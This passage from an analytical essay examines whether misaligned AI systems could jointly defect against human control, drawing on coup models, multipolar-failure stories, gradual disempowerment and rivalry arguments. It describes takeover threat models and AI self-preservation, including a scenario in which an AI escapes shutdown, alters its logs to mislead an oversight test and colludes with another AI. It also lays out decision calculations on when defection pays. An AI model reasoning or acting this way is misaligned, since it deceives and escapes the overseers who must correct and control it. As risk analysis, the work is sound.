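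This matters because a war is a very public event, and copies that read the same reports would have little private information. The formula might then not determine whether they would obey or defect, and a single broadcast could decide the outcome by changing what each system expects the others to do. Morris and Shin use this reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. Each trader learns little about the economy but does learn that all the other traders have heard the same thing.

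People would also respond, and some responses could keep the systems in the obedient equilibrium. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) studied an overseer who wants players to keep choosing one of two actions and can influence them only by releasing information. The overseer says nothing while they keep choosing it. If too many waver, the overseer releases news that will probably make the rest slightly more confident in the preferred action, at a small risk of making them much less confident. They proved that this plan can make the preferred outcome the only equilibrium, and that the overseer would have no reason to abandon it when the time came to act.

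For AI, the news might be a test result for emergency shutdown equipment. The systems would have to believe it, and in some possible state of the world, obeying would have to be a system's best choice even if all the others defected. Koh and colleagues also assume that players reconsider at random moments, a few at a time. But if many copies reacted to the same event in the same second, the overseer would have no time to respond.

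Other responses could make matters worse. The game gives 0 to a system that stays put, but people frightened of AI might shut down obedient systems too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this risk for a single misaligned AI that earns a fixed reward each period until people turn it off. The AI values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, obeying is worth about 50 periods of reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. The AI is therefore better off taking over if it loses less than about 49 periods of reward by doing so. With a 5% chance of shutdown, that threshold rises to about 82, and with no chance of shutdown, the AI is always better off obeying.

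Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI needs no allies, and he proves nothing about groups of AI systems. But indiscriminate shutdowns would have a similar effect in the game with many systems. Suppose people responded to a failed defection by also shutting down loyal systems, which would each lose 6. A defector would still lose 9, but that would be only 3 more than a loyal system lost. The peacetime cut-off would rise from 0.10 to 0.25.

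Finally, either side could offer rewards or make threats to systems that stay put. Suppose that people would give each loyal system a reward worth a after a failed defection, and that victorious defectors would impose a penalty worth d on those who had held out. Then:

T* = (b + d)/(b + d + k + a)

In the crisis example, a reward of 3 would lower the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.14, below the required share of 0.20, and the systems would obey again. A penalty of 3 would raise the peacetime cut-off from 0.10 to 0.31, just above the required share of 0.30, and the systems would defect even in peacetime. Both calculations assume that the systems believe the offer or threat. People in the middle of a war might find it hard to convince an AI system that they would still be able to deliver the reward.

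### What a study of real coups found

In July 2026, Baker and colleagues fitted a global game to the historical record of coups. In their model, an attempt takes place if the expected benefit of a successful coup is above zero. Potential participants then decide whether to join, using uncertain information about the regime's strength. When that uncertainty becomes very small and the loss from failure is set to 1, their cut-off is b/(1 + b), the same formula as above.

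Their records cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, a total of 10,764 country-years. At least one coup attempt occurred in 839 of these, and an attempt succeeded in 376. To estimate how good the plotters' information was, they also needed to know how many people took part, which international datasets rarely record. Instead, they relied on the dataset's labels, treating conspiratorial coups as having the support of less than 10% of potential participants and popular coups as having more than 90%.

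All 198 small coups failed, 305 of the 559 mid-sized ones succeeded, and 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. This fits the idea that participation matters a great deal, but the labels are crude, and a successful coup may look more popular afterwards than it was.

Adding information about each country reduced the sample to 5,076 country-years, 398 of them with coups. The estimated benefit of a coup was lower in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries, and in those with older regimes. In a simulation, increasing democracy by one standard deviation reduced the number of coup attempts by about 7%. The estimates of regime strength were much less precise, because only years with coup attempts provide evidence about it.

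Coup-proofing, meaning arrangements to protect a government from its own forces, was unexpectedly associated with weaker regimes. In the simulation, increasing coup-proofing by one standard deviation left the number of attempts unchanged but produced about 15% more successful coups. Baker and colleagues do not interpret the estimates as causal, and suggest that governments may adopt these measures because they are already vulnerable. Similarly, if the AI companies with the most safeguards turned out to have the most incidents, that would not show that the safeguards had failed.

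Better information had little effect on the number of attempts or successes, but it reduced the number of failed large coups from three to about one. The plotters' information seems to have been poor. The estimated error in their private signals was about 1 to 1.75 times as large as the unexplained variation in regime strength, so real coups were far from the case with tiny errors, in which nearly everyone makes the same choice. Baker and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to global games as a description of how people behave. In some of these experiments, simpler models in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do often fitted better.

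The study can't show whether a strong regime deters coup attempts, because the model makes attempts depend only on the benefits. Whether strong safeguards deter AI systems is one of the most important things to know, since much of the case for improving them rests on that effect. An equivalent study of AI systems would need many attempted defections, including successful ones, and a count of the systems that took part in each. No such record exists, so any values of b, k and T for AI are guesses. The formula can still show whether a change in the punishment, the required share or the treatment of loyal systems would push systems toward or away from defecting, if they weigh gains and losses at all.

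## The case that competition and deterrence drive the catastrophe, whatever the AI systems want

In the coup model, people keep or lose control depending on what AI systems expect to gain by defecting. Critch argued that people could also lose control without any AI system weighing whether to defect. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch wrote with advice from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, company or machine causes it. The damage comes from a process that continues regardless of who takes part, such as companies competing for business or states threatening each other to deter attacks.

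### What makes a process robust and agent-agnostic

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route and the rest follow. Talking the whole group out of going might be easier than keeping one walker away. Critch thought some routes to catastrophe could work the same way. In those cases, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not prevent the outcome, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which they all operate.

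A process this hard to divert usually contains a control loop, something that pushes the process back on course after a disturbance. A thermostat does this for room temperature. On the walk, stragglers catch up when they notice the gap. In a market, competition is the control loop, because a company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or closes. Critch did not treat these processes as agents, and nobody has to want the result. Finding the control loop lets us predict roughly where things are heading without knowing which company will take which step.

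Gilbert, commenting online as tkgilbert, wrote that a process is agent-agnostic if roles such as producer and consumer explain its outcome better than the decisions of particular firms do. We would then judge whether a market is heading for disaster by asking whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. These processes can also do good. Critch supported a proposal for organizations to compete at supplying solutions to AI risks, because this competition would help regulation keep up with the technology.

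### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and software companies turn it into management assistants. The assistants study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend decisions. Soon managers let the software direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading mainly with each other because they can close deals faster. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

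At this point, goods are plentiful and cheap, so few people have much to complain about and it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

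That is version 1a. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and one of the automated companies develops the management software later. In version 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep handling the money, while governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

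The three versions differ in which jobs are automated first, who handles the money and how hard governments try to keep up. In all of them, companies that automate more displace companies that automate less, until people can no longer intervene. Critch also wrote a much faster version, in which within 150 days almost every major company does business with automated organizations that trade in a digital currency.

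Critch wrote the stories, so their identical endings don't show that competition would be so hard to resist. One reader, who asks every researcher they mentor to study the post, objected that nearly all the stories assume an efficient economy. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that automates too much. Either would weaken the control loop. The stories also assume that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices, so none of the companies cares enough about human survival to stop. Researchers disagree about whether aligning each company's systems would change the ending.

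### Flash War

In Critch's other main story, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, the systems respond to any apparent attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. In version 1b, people watch each system's output and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system then malfunctions. It starts the war itself in 1a, and in 1b it misinforms the people watching it, who start the war as instructed. Everyone dies in both versions. Keeping a person in the loop adds little protection if that person has only the system's information and a strict order to retaliate.

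Critch accepts that Flash War is an accident, but also counts deterrence as an essential cause, along with the distrust between the two countries and their lack of any way to de-escalate. If the countries had not threatened to annihilate each other, the same malfunction would probably have caused only diplomatic embarrassment. Critch agrees that a more reliable detection system would make Flash War less likely. However, repairing country A's system could still leave both countries just as exposed to the next fault.

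However, Version 1b is less agent-agnostic than it looks. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have passed on the warning as real. Critch does think the speed of a war matters, because a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace.

Two years before Critch's post, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this kind of danger structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought analysts focused too much on the last step before a disaster, when a person misuses a system or a system goes wrong. In many situations, changing what one person or machine does would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, asking why the slope had become so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

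The First World War is one historical example. European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a largely defensive crisis into a general war, even though the railways worked as their designers intended. AI could create similar pressure by making missile submarines easier to find. A government that feared losing its ability to strike back would be tempted to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself and no AI system took part in the fighting.

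Competition can also cause accidents that look technical. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Almost every accident has some structural cause like this, so *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a separate category for risks with important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

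Critch also drew on Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which describes tightly coupled systems. The parts of such a system affect each other so quickly and directly that there is little time to stop a fault from spreading. Critch thought that building these systems was itself a robust agent-agnostic process, because engineers often deal with the problems of one tight connection by adding another. The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 is a recent example of the danger. *When AI Agents Misbehave* (Woods, 2025) describes how a breakdown in one layer of shared infrastructure cut off critical services for many seemingly unrelated organizations.

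### Two explanations of the same catastrophe

Critch explains the Production Web scenario in two ways. In the first, many agents destroy humanity through their combined behaviour, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. In the second, competitive pressure to produce more leads to processes that gradually exclude people, first from controlling the world and then from existing in it.

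Critch considered both explanations correct, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. They complement each other because they suggest different remedies. If we look at the agents, we would try to give each one a strong preference against marginalizing people. If we look at the process, we would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary, but acknowledged that researchers had not yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable.

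This position is more modest than the claim that motives don't matter. Another reader agreed that structural problems were real and that Critch had described them well, but thought "the bulk of the problem IS about agency" and that the post would distract people from it. Critch's stories show only that a catastrophe without a culprit is conceivable, so they can't settle that disagreement.

### How competition moves power to AI systems

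The most developed version of the process argument is now gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people today. Voting and consumer choice help, but the paper argues that these systems' dependence on human work may matter more. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight for it. Even a totalitarian state needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

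If AI did this work, states would no longer need people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues, like Shulman, expect rivalry between states to push them towards using AI for it. If only some countries held back, the states with the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least power. As a remedy, a government might tax AI companies to pay its citizens an income, but the citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

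None of this requires an AI system to scheme or seize power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how a similar shift could begin in ordinary work. Teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone by being more efficient, even if what they produce reflects human values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to artificial general intelligence. The estimate is a personal judgement, but governments already face the kind of pressure it assumes. In January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, AI agents to help manage battles,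 and a board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Testing is one of the main ways a military could discover that a system was misaligned.

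One administration's strategy isn't enough to show that this process is agent-agnostic, because a different secretary might have written a more cautious strategy. But caution might not change the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary who was well aware of the accident risks. Work expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". If both sides had officials like Work, each would wait for the other, but if either went ahead, the other would probably follow.

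It would also be hard to tell how far the process had gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems could decline so subtly that nobody would notice until people had already given up authority. Researchers still lack a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

### Would the people in charge let it happen?

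The main difficulty with the process argument is that only a few states and companies lead in AI, and the people who run them have much to lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why these few dozen people would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. They would be in a repeated game, where each side can benefit from cooperating now so that the other keeps cooperating later. The post considers it much more likely that most people would lose power while a small elite kept it. Its guess is that, if developers had solved technical alignment, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

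The same post also makes the opposing case, and its best point is about verification. Suppose two countries want to stop racing and ask their AI systems to guarantee the deal. One country's system could check the other's only by inspecting its training data and code. The other country would refuse because the inspecting system might pass on its secrets, and neither system would be trusted to inspect the other until someone had inspected it first.

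A co-author of the 2025 paper replied that the people nominally in charge of a state or large corporation are often closer to its servants. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The commenter thought a closer AI equivalent would be for AI systems to take some countries violently while others surrendered without a fight. If that is right, a handover that begins gradually could still end in something like joint defection.

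Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that reinforces it. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing can organize and fight back, and Jedlička thinks major social conflict could begin before advanced AI arrives. Such conflict could make joint defection less likely by slowing the transfer of power to AI systems, or more likely by creating an emergency in which people lose track of what their systems are doing.

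Competition might not be necessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals and the goal of promoting human welfare could find it rational to bring about the same loss of human influence, because people's power to overrule it would be an obstacle whatever its goal. If so, ending the race between states would remove only one cause of disempowerment.

### Which steps of joint defection depend on what the systems want

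Critch's stories and *Gradual Disempowerment* are not about joint defection. But in the online discussion of the paper, one coauthor said they were interested in the subject in good part because they thought gradual disempowerment increases the risk of a takeover, much as a race between developers does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions could slowly wear down society's resilience until a critical event triggers a sudden catastrophe.

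Together, these ideas suggest an argument that goes further than any of them. Competition moves power to AI systems, and deterrence produces crises in which people are distracted and neither side dares to switch anything off, so it hardly matters which system defects first.

We can test this argument by changing the agents and seeing what still happens. Replacing an agent with another in the same role, such as a different general, shows whether the agent's identity matters. Replacing every misaligned AI system with an aligned one shows whether motives matter. The table applies both tests to the five conditions for joint defection.

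| Condition | Another agent in the same role | All systems aligned |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems hold enough power | Still met if competition is strong | Still met |
| Many systems are misaligned | Still met if developers use similar methods | Not met |
| Misaligned systems behave well while defection would fail | Still met if the replacement also waits | Does not apply |
| A crisis makes defection worthwhile | Usually still met | The crisis happens, but no system wants to exploit it |
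| One defection makes others more likely | Depends on the system's role | Not met |

The transfer of power and the crisis itself don't depend on what AI systems want, but they can depend on particular people or states when few others could take their place. Customers of a logistics company that refuses to automate can switch to one of its many competitors, but a superpower that refuses takes away much of its only rival's reason to hurry.

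It is only partly true that any system could defect first. Among thousands of similar trading systems, it would make little difference which one started, but a system that monitors the others could matter far more. A cascade that depends on every link, like the riot in Granovetter's crowd of 100, is also fragile. It would be robust only if it could continue in several ways.

Competition and deterrence could destroy human control whatever the AI systems want. A Flash War, for example, could start without either country's system wanting anything. But a joint defection requires misaligned systems, however fierce the competition or severe the crisis.

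Competition could also keep misaligned systems in use that cautious people would otherwise withdraw. A company that withdraws a suspect model for six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a military may keep using a model it has doubts about because its rival has a better one. Withdrawing suspect models would work as a safeguard only if all the competitors did it, or if doing so put no one at a disadvantage.

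In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model that tracks the behaviour of AI systems rather than their individual identities. It divides the work AI systems do to build new AI systems into cooperative work, which makes future systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident. Under the model's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of all AI labour. If accidents are half as common, it stays just under 10%.

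In the model, whether people keep control depends on whether they find and correct bad behaviour faster than it spreads, and there is no single moment at which they hand control over. Many of the numbers are rough guesses, and EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which it acknowledges is not true today. If only some misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would stay small.

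In the blockade scenario, engineers might catch the logistics system a week before it starts diverting fuel. If they replaced only that system, the two states would still be close to war and just as dependent on AI, and one of the trading systems might defect first. Even if they could replace every misaligned system, so that the fuel went where the officers sent it, the two air defence systems would still be watching each other for signs of an attack.

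## The case against joint defection: rivalry, a single winner, or plain accident

For a joint defection to succeed, the misaligned AI systems have to leave each other alone while they act against people. Some sceptics think the systems would have too much to fear from one another to do this. Others expect one system to get so far ahead that it would need no allies, and others think a huge accident is more likely than any kind of takeover.

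### Rivals have reasons to act early and to inform on each other

Two AI systems that each want control of the world's computers can't both get it. If the logistics system in the blockade scenario took control of every data centre, a trading system that wanted to use them differently would have gained nothing by helping, and the winner might delete it. Successive versions of one product could also be rivals. If developers change a system's goal in an update, the new version may not share the old one's goal, so the old version would have to act before the update.

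A misaligned system with rivals might therefore not wait for a crisis. Suppose it would have a 1% chance of overpowering people if it attacked today, and that this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%. Suppose also that it has no equal today, but that the number of equally powerful systems, including itself, grows by half every year. After people lose, each of these systems has the same chance of defeating the rest. The first system's overall chance of winning is then its chance of overpowering people divided by the number of contenders. This peaks at just under 7% after a little more than six and a half years, so the system should wait until then. If we swap the two growth rates, every year of waiting lowers its overall chance, so its best choice is to attack immediately with a 1% chance.

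By this reasoning, the weakest misaligned systems would be the most reckless. People would see a long series of failed attacks, and each would give them another reason to tighten security. But the growth rates are invented, and a system facing more and more rivals might do better to delay them than to attack. For example, it could stage an incident that frightened people into halting the development of new AI.

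A system could also inform on the others to people, which would remove competitors and earn people's trust. Suppose that 20 systems are in a plot and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that they all keep quiet is about 36%. With 100 systems, it is about 0.6%. These figures depend heavily on the systems choosing independently. If all the plotters were copies of one model and always made the same choice, the chance of silence would be 95% however many there were.

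In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can deliberately make collusion fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed without everyone's help. To make it as hard as possible, developers can use many different systems that have little contact, know little about the wider situation and could collude successfully only if none of them broke ranks. Drexler thinks developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to do this. Several different systems competing to propose a plan will probably produce a better one, and separate critics will catch more of its mistakes. A model that stays fixed and handles each problem afresh also gives more stable results.

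Drexler adapted this argument from an earlier report on AI systems that answer questions, and it is strongest as advice about what to build. It fits a panel of AI advisers better than a wartime supply network, where a system that manages a port deals with the same railway and customs systems every day and can watch what they do. A joint defection also wouldn't need every system to take part. If 30% of AI-run power is enough, the plot can survive many refusals, although one credible informer might end it.

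### Why rivals might defect together anyway

Rivalry makes an alliance harder, but it doesn't rule one out. Imagine two misaligned systems that would each have a 50% chance of winning if they left each other alone. If one attacked the other by surprise, the attacker's chance would be 51% and the victim's 10%. If both attacked, each would have a 20% chance. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 20%, a prisoner's dilemma. But this result depends on a surprise attack improving the attacker's chance by one percentage point. If the attacker's chance were 49% instead, neither system would have a reason to attack a peaceful partner, and there would be two equilibria, one where both keep the peace and one where both attack.

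Rival AI systems could also agree in advance on how to divide the spoils. A system with a 60% chance of winning a war could accept 60% of the spoils, and neither side would waste anything on fighting. Human states go to war even though a settlement like this is nearly always available, largely because they can't verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises. AI systems might have less trouble with this if they could inspect each other's code, but a large neural network's goals aren't written in its code, so an inspection might reveal very little.

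The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the agreements to work. In a passage quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, an online discussion, he describes 20 superintelligent systems with different goals and says they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. People couldn't join the agreements because they couldn't reason reliably about the systems' code.

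One participant in the discussion thought that even human-level coordination skill would probably be enough for AI systems to defect together. European powers fought each other constantly and still managed to divide much of the world between them, often cutting out the local allies who had helped them. The participant also asked which coalitions would last. People and most of the AI systems might gang up on one AI system, but then there would have to be a next target, and people would become less valuable as allies as AI improved.

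A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that AI systems could become powerful, but doubted that they would "naturally form a coalition" against people. The first participant had compared AI systems to humans ganging up on horses. The sceptic agreed that horses are much worse at coordinating than humans, but pointed out that horses didn't build humans and humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

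The first participant answered with an imaginary island whose inhabitants bring in European servants and craftsmen from 1500 onwards, but forbid themselves to learn how European technology works. By 1800, the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the economy. The islanders would be unwise to feel safe just because the Europeans arrived as servants. This answers the point about service well, but the participant assumed that the Europeans would act as a bloc, which the sceptic doubted.

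Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 suggests that allies may need to agree on very little. In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, Beissinger (2013) described its participants as a "negative coalition", held together by what they opposed. The study relied mainly on a survey of 1,801 Ukrainians in March 2005, in which 19% said they had taken part. In *Why we should be sober about the long-term prospects of stable democracy*, Beissinger reports that the participants fell into three roughly equal groups: socialists, nationalists who favoured markets and nationalists who opposed them. They had protested in the name of democracy, but only 34% of them wanted a multiparty system. The coalition still won, although it broke up soon afterwards.

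The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Ukraine's protesters shared a language and a national identity, which Beissinger thinks helped hold them together, and AI systems from rival countries might have nothing similar. The protesters also had less to fear from each other, because a faction that lost out after the revolution could contest the next election. Allies with opposed aims can win together, but we should expect AI systems to hesitate more before joining forces, since one that later lost out to its former allies might not survive.

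### Hanson's objection about agents and their employers

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano with a different argument, based on economic research into what happens when one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for them. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often keep something extra, called an agency rent. For example, a financial adviser collects an agency rent by recommending the funds that pay the highest commission.

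Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in line with the work agents do. If AI systems did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much to them but still gain overall. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that they became catastrophic. Hanson knew of nothing in the research to support this. Most of the models assume perfectly rational, in effect infinitely clever, agents, yet the losses are usually modest.

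Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable ministers. But England had a twelve-year-old king in 1483, Edward V, and his uncle and protector took the throne within three months. One case doesn't refute a claim about averages, but it does show that the worst outcome for a weak principal may be different in kind from overpaying a minister.

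Carlier and Davidson (2020) made a similar reply in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high agency rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and then use the accumulated wealth and influence against people. Their behavior would fit the economists' models until they turned on people, because the models measure how much an agent takes but leave out what it does with the gains.

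Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had hardly studied principals who were less capable than their agents. After a long search and asking several specialists, they knew of two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most principal-agent models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes them harder to manage, so the research he relied on gives no particular reason to think joint defection is unlikely.

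Carlier and Davidson conceded that if people couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts, people would soon notice and stop using them. They also conceded that AI systems might face more competition than human workers do, because AI systems are easy to copy, and that this would limit their rents. They still found it very plausible that AI systems would collect some. Smaller rents would slow down an AI system that had to buy its influence. But the logistics system in the blockade scenario doesn't need savings, because its operators have already put it in charge of the fuel.

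### One system gets far ahead

All of this assumes that several AI systems have comparable power. *What failure looks like* concedes that they might not. Christiano wrote that if AI went fast enough from roughly human ability to far beyond it (a fast "takeoff"), he would expect something closer to the older picture of a takeover by a single system. AI systems would then have less time to spread through the economy before anything went wrong. The basic problems would be much the same, but they would occur inside an AI lab rather than across the world.

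The faster AI improves, the more a short lead is worth. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year on some measure, a developer one month ahead of its rivals would lead them by about 6%. If it doubled every week, the same one-month lead would make the developer's systems about 20 times as able as its rivals'. The leading system might then be able to defeat the other systems and humans combined, and its plans would not depend on what any other system did.

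Hanson had argued for years against the idea of a single winner before replying to Christiano. Nearly all innovation in history has come in small steps spread across many industries and places, and most of the world has ended up sharing even the largest advances. A single winner would also need rivals that couldn't copy, steal or buy what it had. Christiano's readers suggested another route to a single winner, in which AI-run companies merge because AI systems can coordinate much more easily than people. Some countries might forbid the mergers, but others would allow them to compete, until one AI system ran a whole economy.

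AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores how much difference a close race would make. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has one dominant American company, OpenBrain. In one ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down without a struggle. In the new scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists.

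Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's computer security and uses that role to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese system, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It gets around its company's monitoring and agrees to work with the stolen copy. The two combine into one organization of several hundred thousand running copies so that neither can seize power alone.

Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. An AI system that truthfully reports a plot can therefore still fail to convince people.

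The president orders Agent-4 to be shut down anyway, but it has already escaped. It publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it, and more than a dozen do. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups so that frightened governments will want its protection, and it spreads hostility toward the United States. As tension rises, several countries put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles. An Iranian drone swarm then hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

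In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems wait for a crisis, but Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, by now renamed Deep-2, create one. Even then, they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and when the United States responds with restraint, they contact Elara-3 and offer to negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. This part of the deal is hidden inside a public arms control treaty, and only the highest levels of the US government know about it.

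The scenario assumes a fast takeoff but has no single winner, because theft, leaked weights and a forced merger of American companies keep moving the lead from one side to another. Its misaligned systems bargain with each other and then with an aligned one, which supports the reply to the rivalry argument, at least as a story.

The story also shows how much such a bargain would require. The systems can't trust each other's promises, so they design a new AI system to enforce the deal, and governments spend nearly a year manufacturing chips that will run nothing else. Until the chips are ready, the treaty relies on physical inspections and on shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Misaligned systems that wanted to defect together in the first week of a war couldn't arrange any of this. They would need a simpler reason to trust each other, or would have to act without trust.

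AI Futures Project states that, besides the close race and the fast takeoff, the scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the US government reacts more competently, and AI systems are better at manipulating people. The scenario's author considered it just as plausible that the deal would collapse, in which case the misaligned systems would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. The author chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

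There could also be several local winners. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, one commenter imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human control, with the AI-run and human-run states then coexisting. In that scenario, AI systems would have defected together in some countries but failed to defect, or never tried, in others.

### A breakdown that no system wants

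An accident needs fewer assumptions than any of these scenarios. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical one in July 2028. A minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for much of the internet. Its customers' AI agents start servers at other cloud companies, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Businesses with their own servers switch to them, and electricity demand rises so sharply that the power companies' agents begin rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connections and pull over, trapping ambulances behind them. Small investors' trading agents worsen the confusion by trying to profit from it.

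In the story, hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars, even though each agent did what its owner wanted. The traffic spike did look like an attack, and the power grid was overloaded. Better alignment between each agent and its owner wouldn't have helped, and neither would a search for hidden motives.

The essay is fiction, and its author expects experts to quibble with the details, but its general point is hard to dismiss. A society that depended on AI heavily enough for joint defection to succeed would also be vulnerable to a large accident. The accident would probably happen first, because it wouldn't require the systems to be misaligned or clever enough to hide it. It might prevent joint defection if people responded by installing manual controls and keeping them.

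The accident view is weakest at explaining why people wouldn't recover. In the essay, authorities close the markets, engineers work frantically and order returns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes recoverable failures from those that end in extinction or permanent collapse. To end that way, a failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and they then have to fail to preserve or rebuild enough to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in many places and conditions, so some might be able to adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. The analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but it rightly places the burden of proof on those who claim an accident would end this way.

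Joint defection faces the same burden, since systems that take over the fuel supply for a week may not be able to keep it. But defecting systems, unlike a software bug, could resist repair. If an engineer tried to fix a power company's software, an influence-seeking system might lock the engineer out or falsely report that the work is finished. We should therefore expect joint defection to be harder to recover from than an accident that does the same initial damage. The main exception is an accident that does irreversible harm before anyone can react, such as Critch's Flash War.

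### Telling the cases apart

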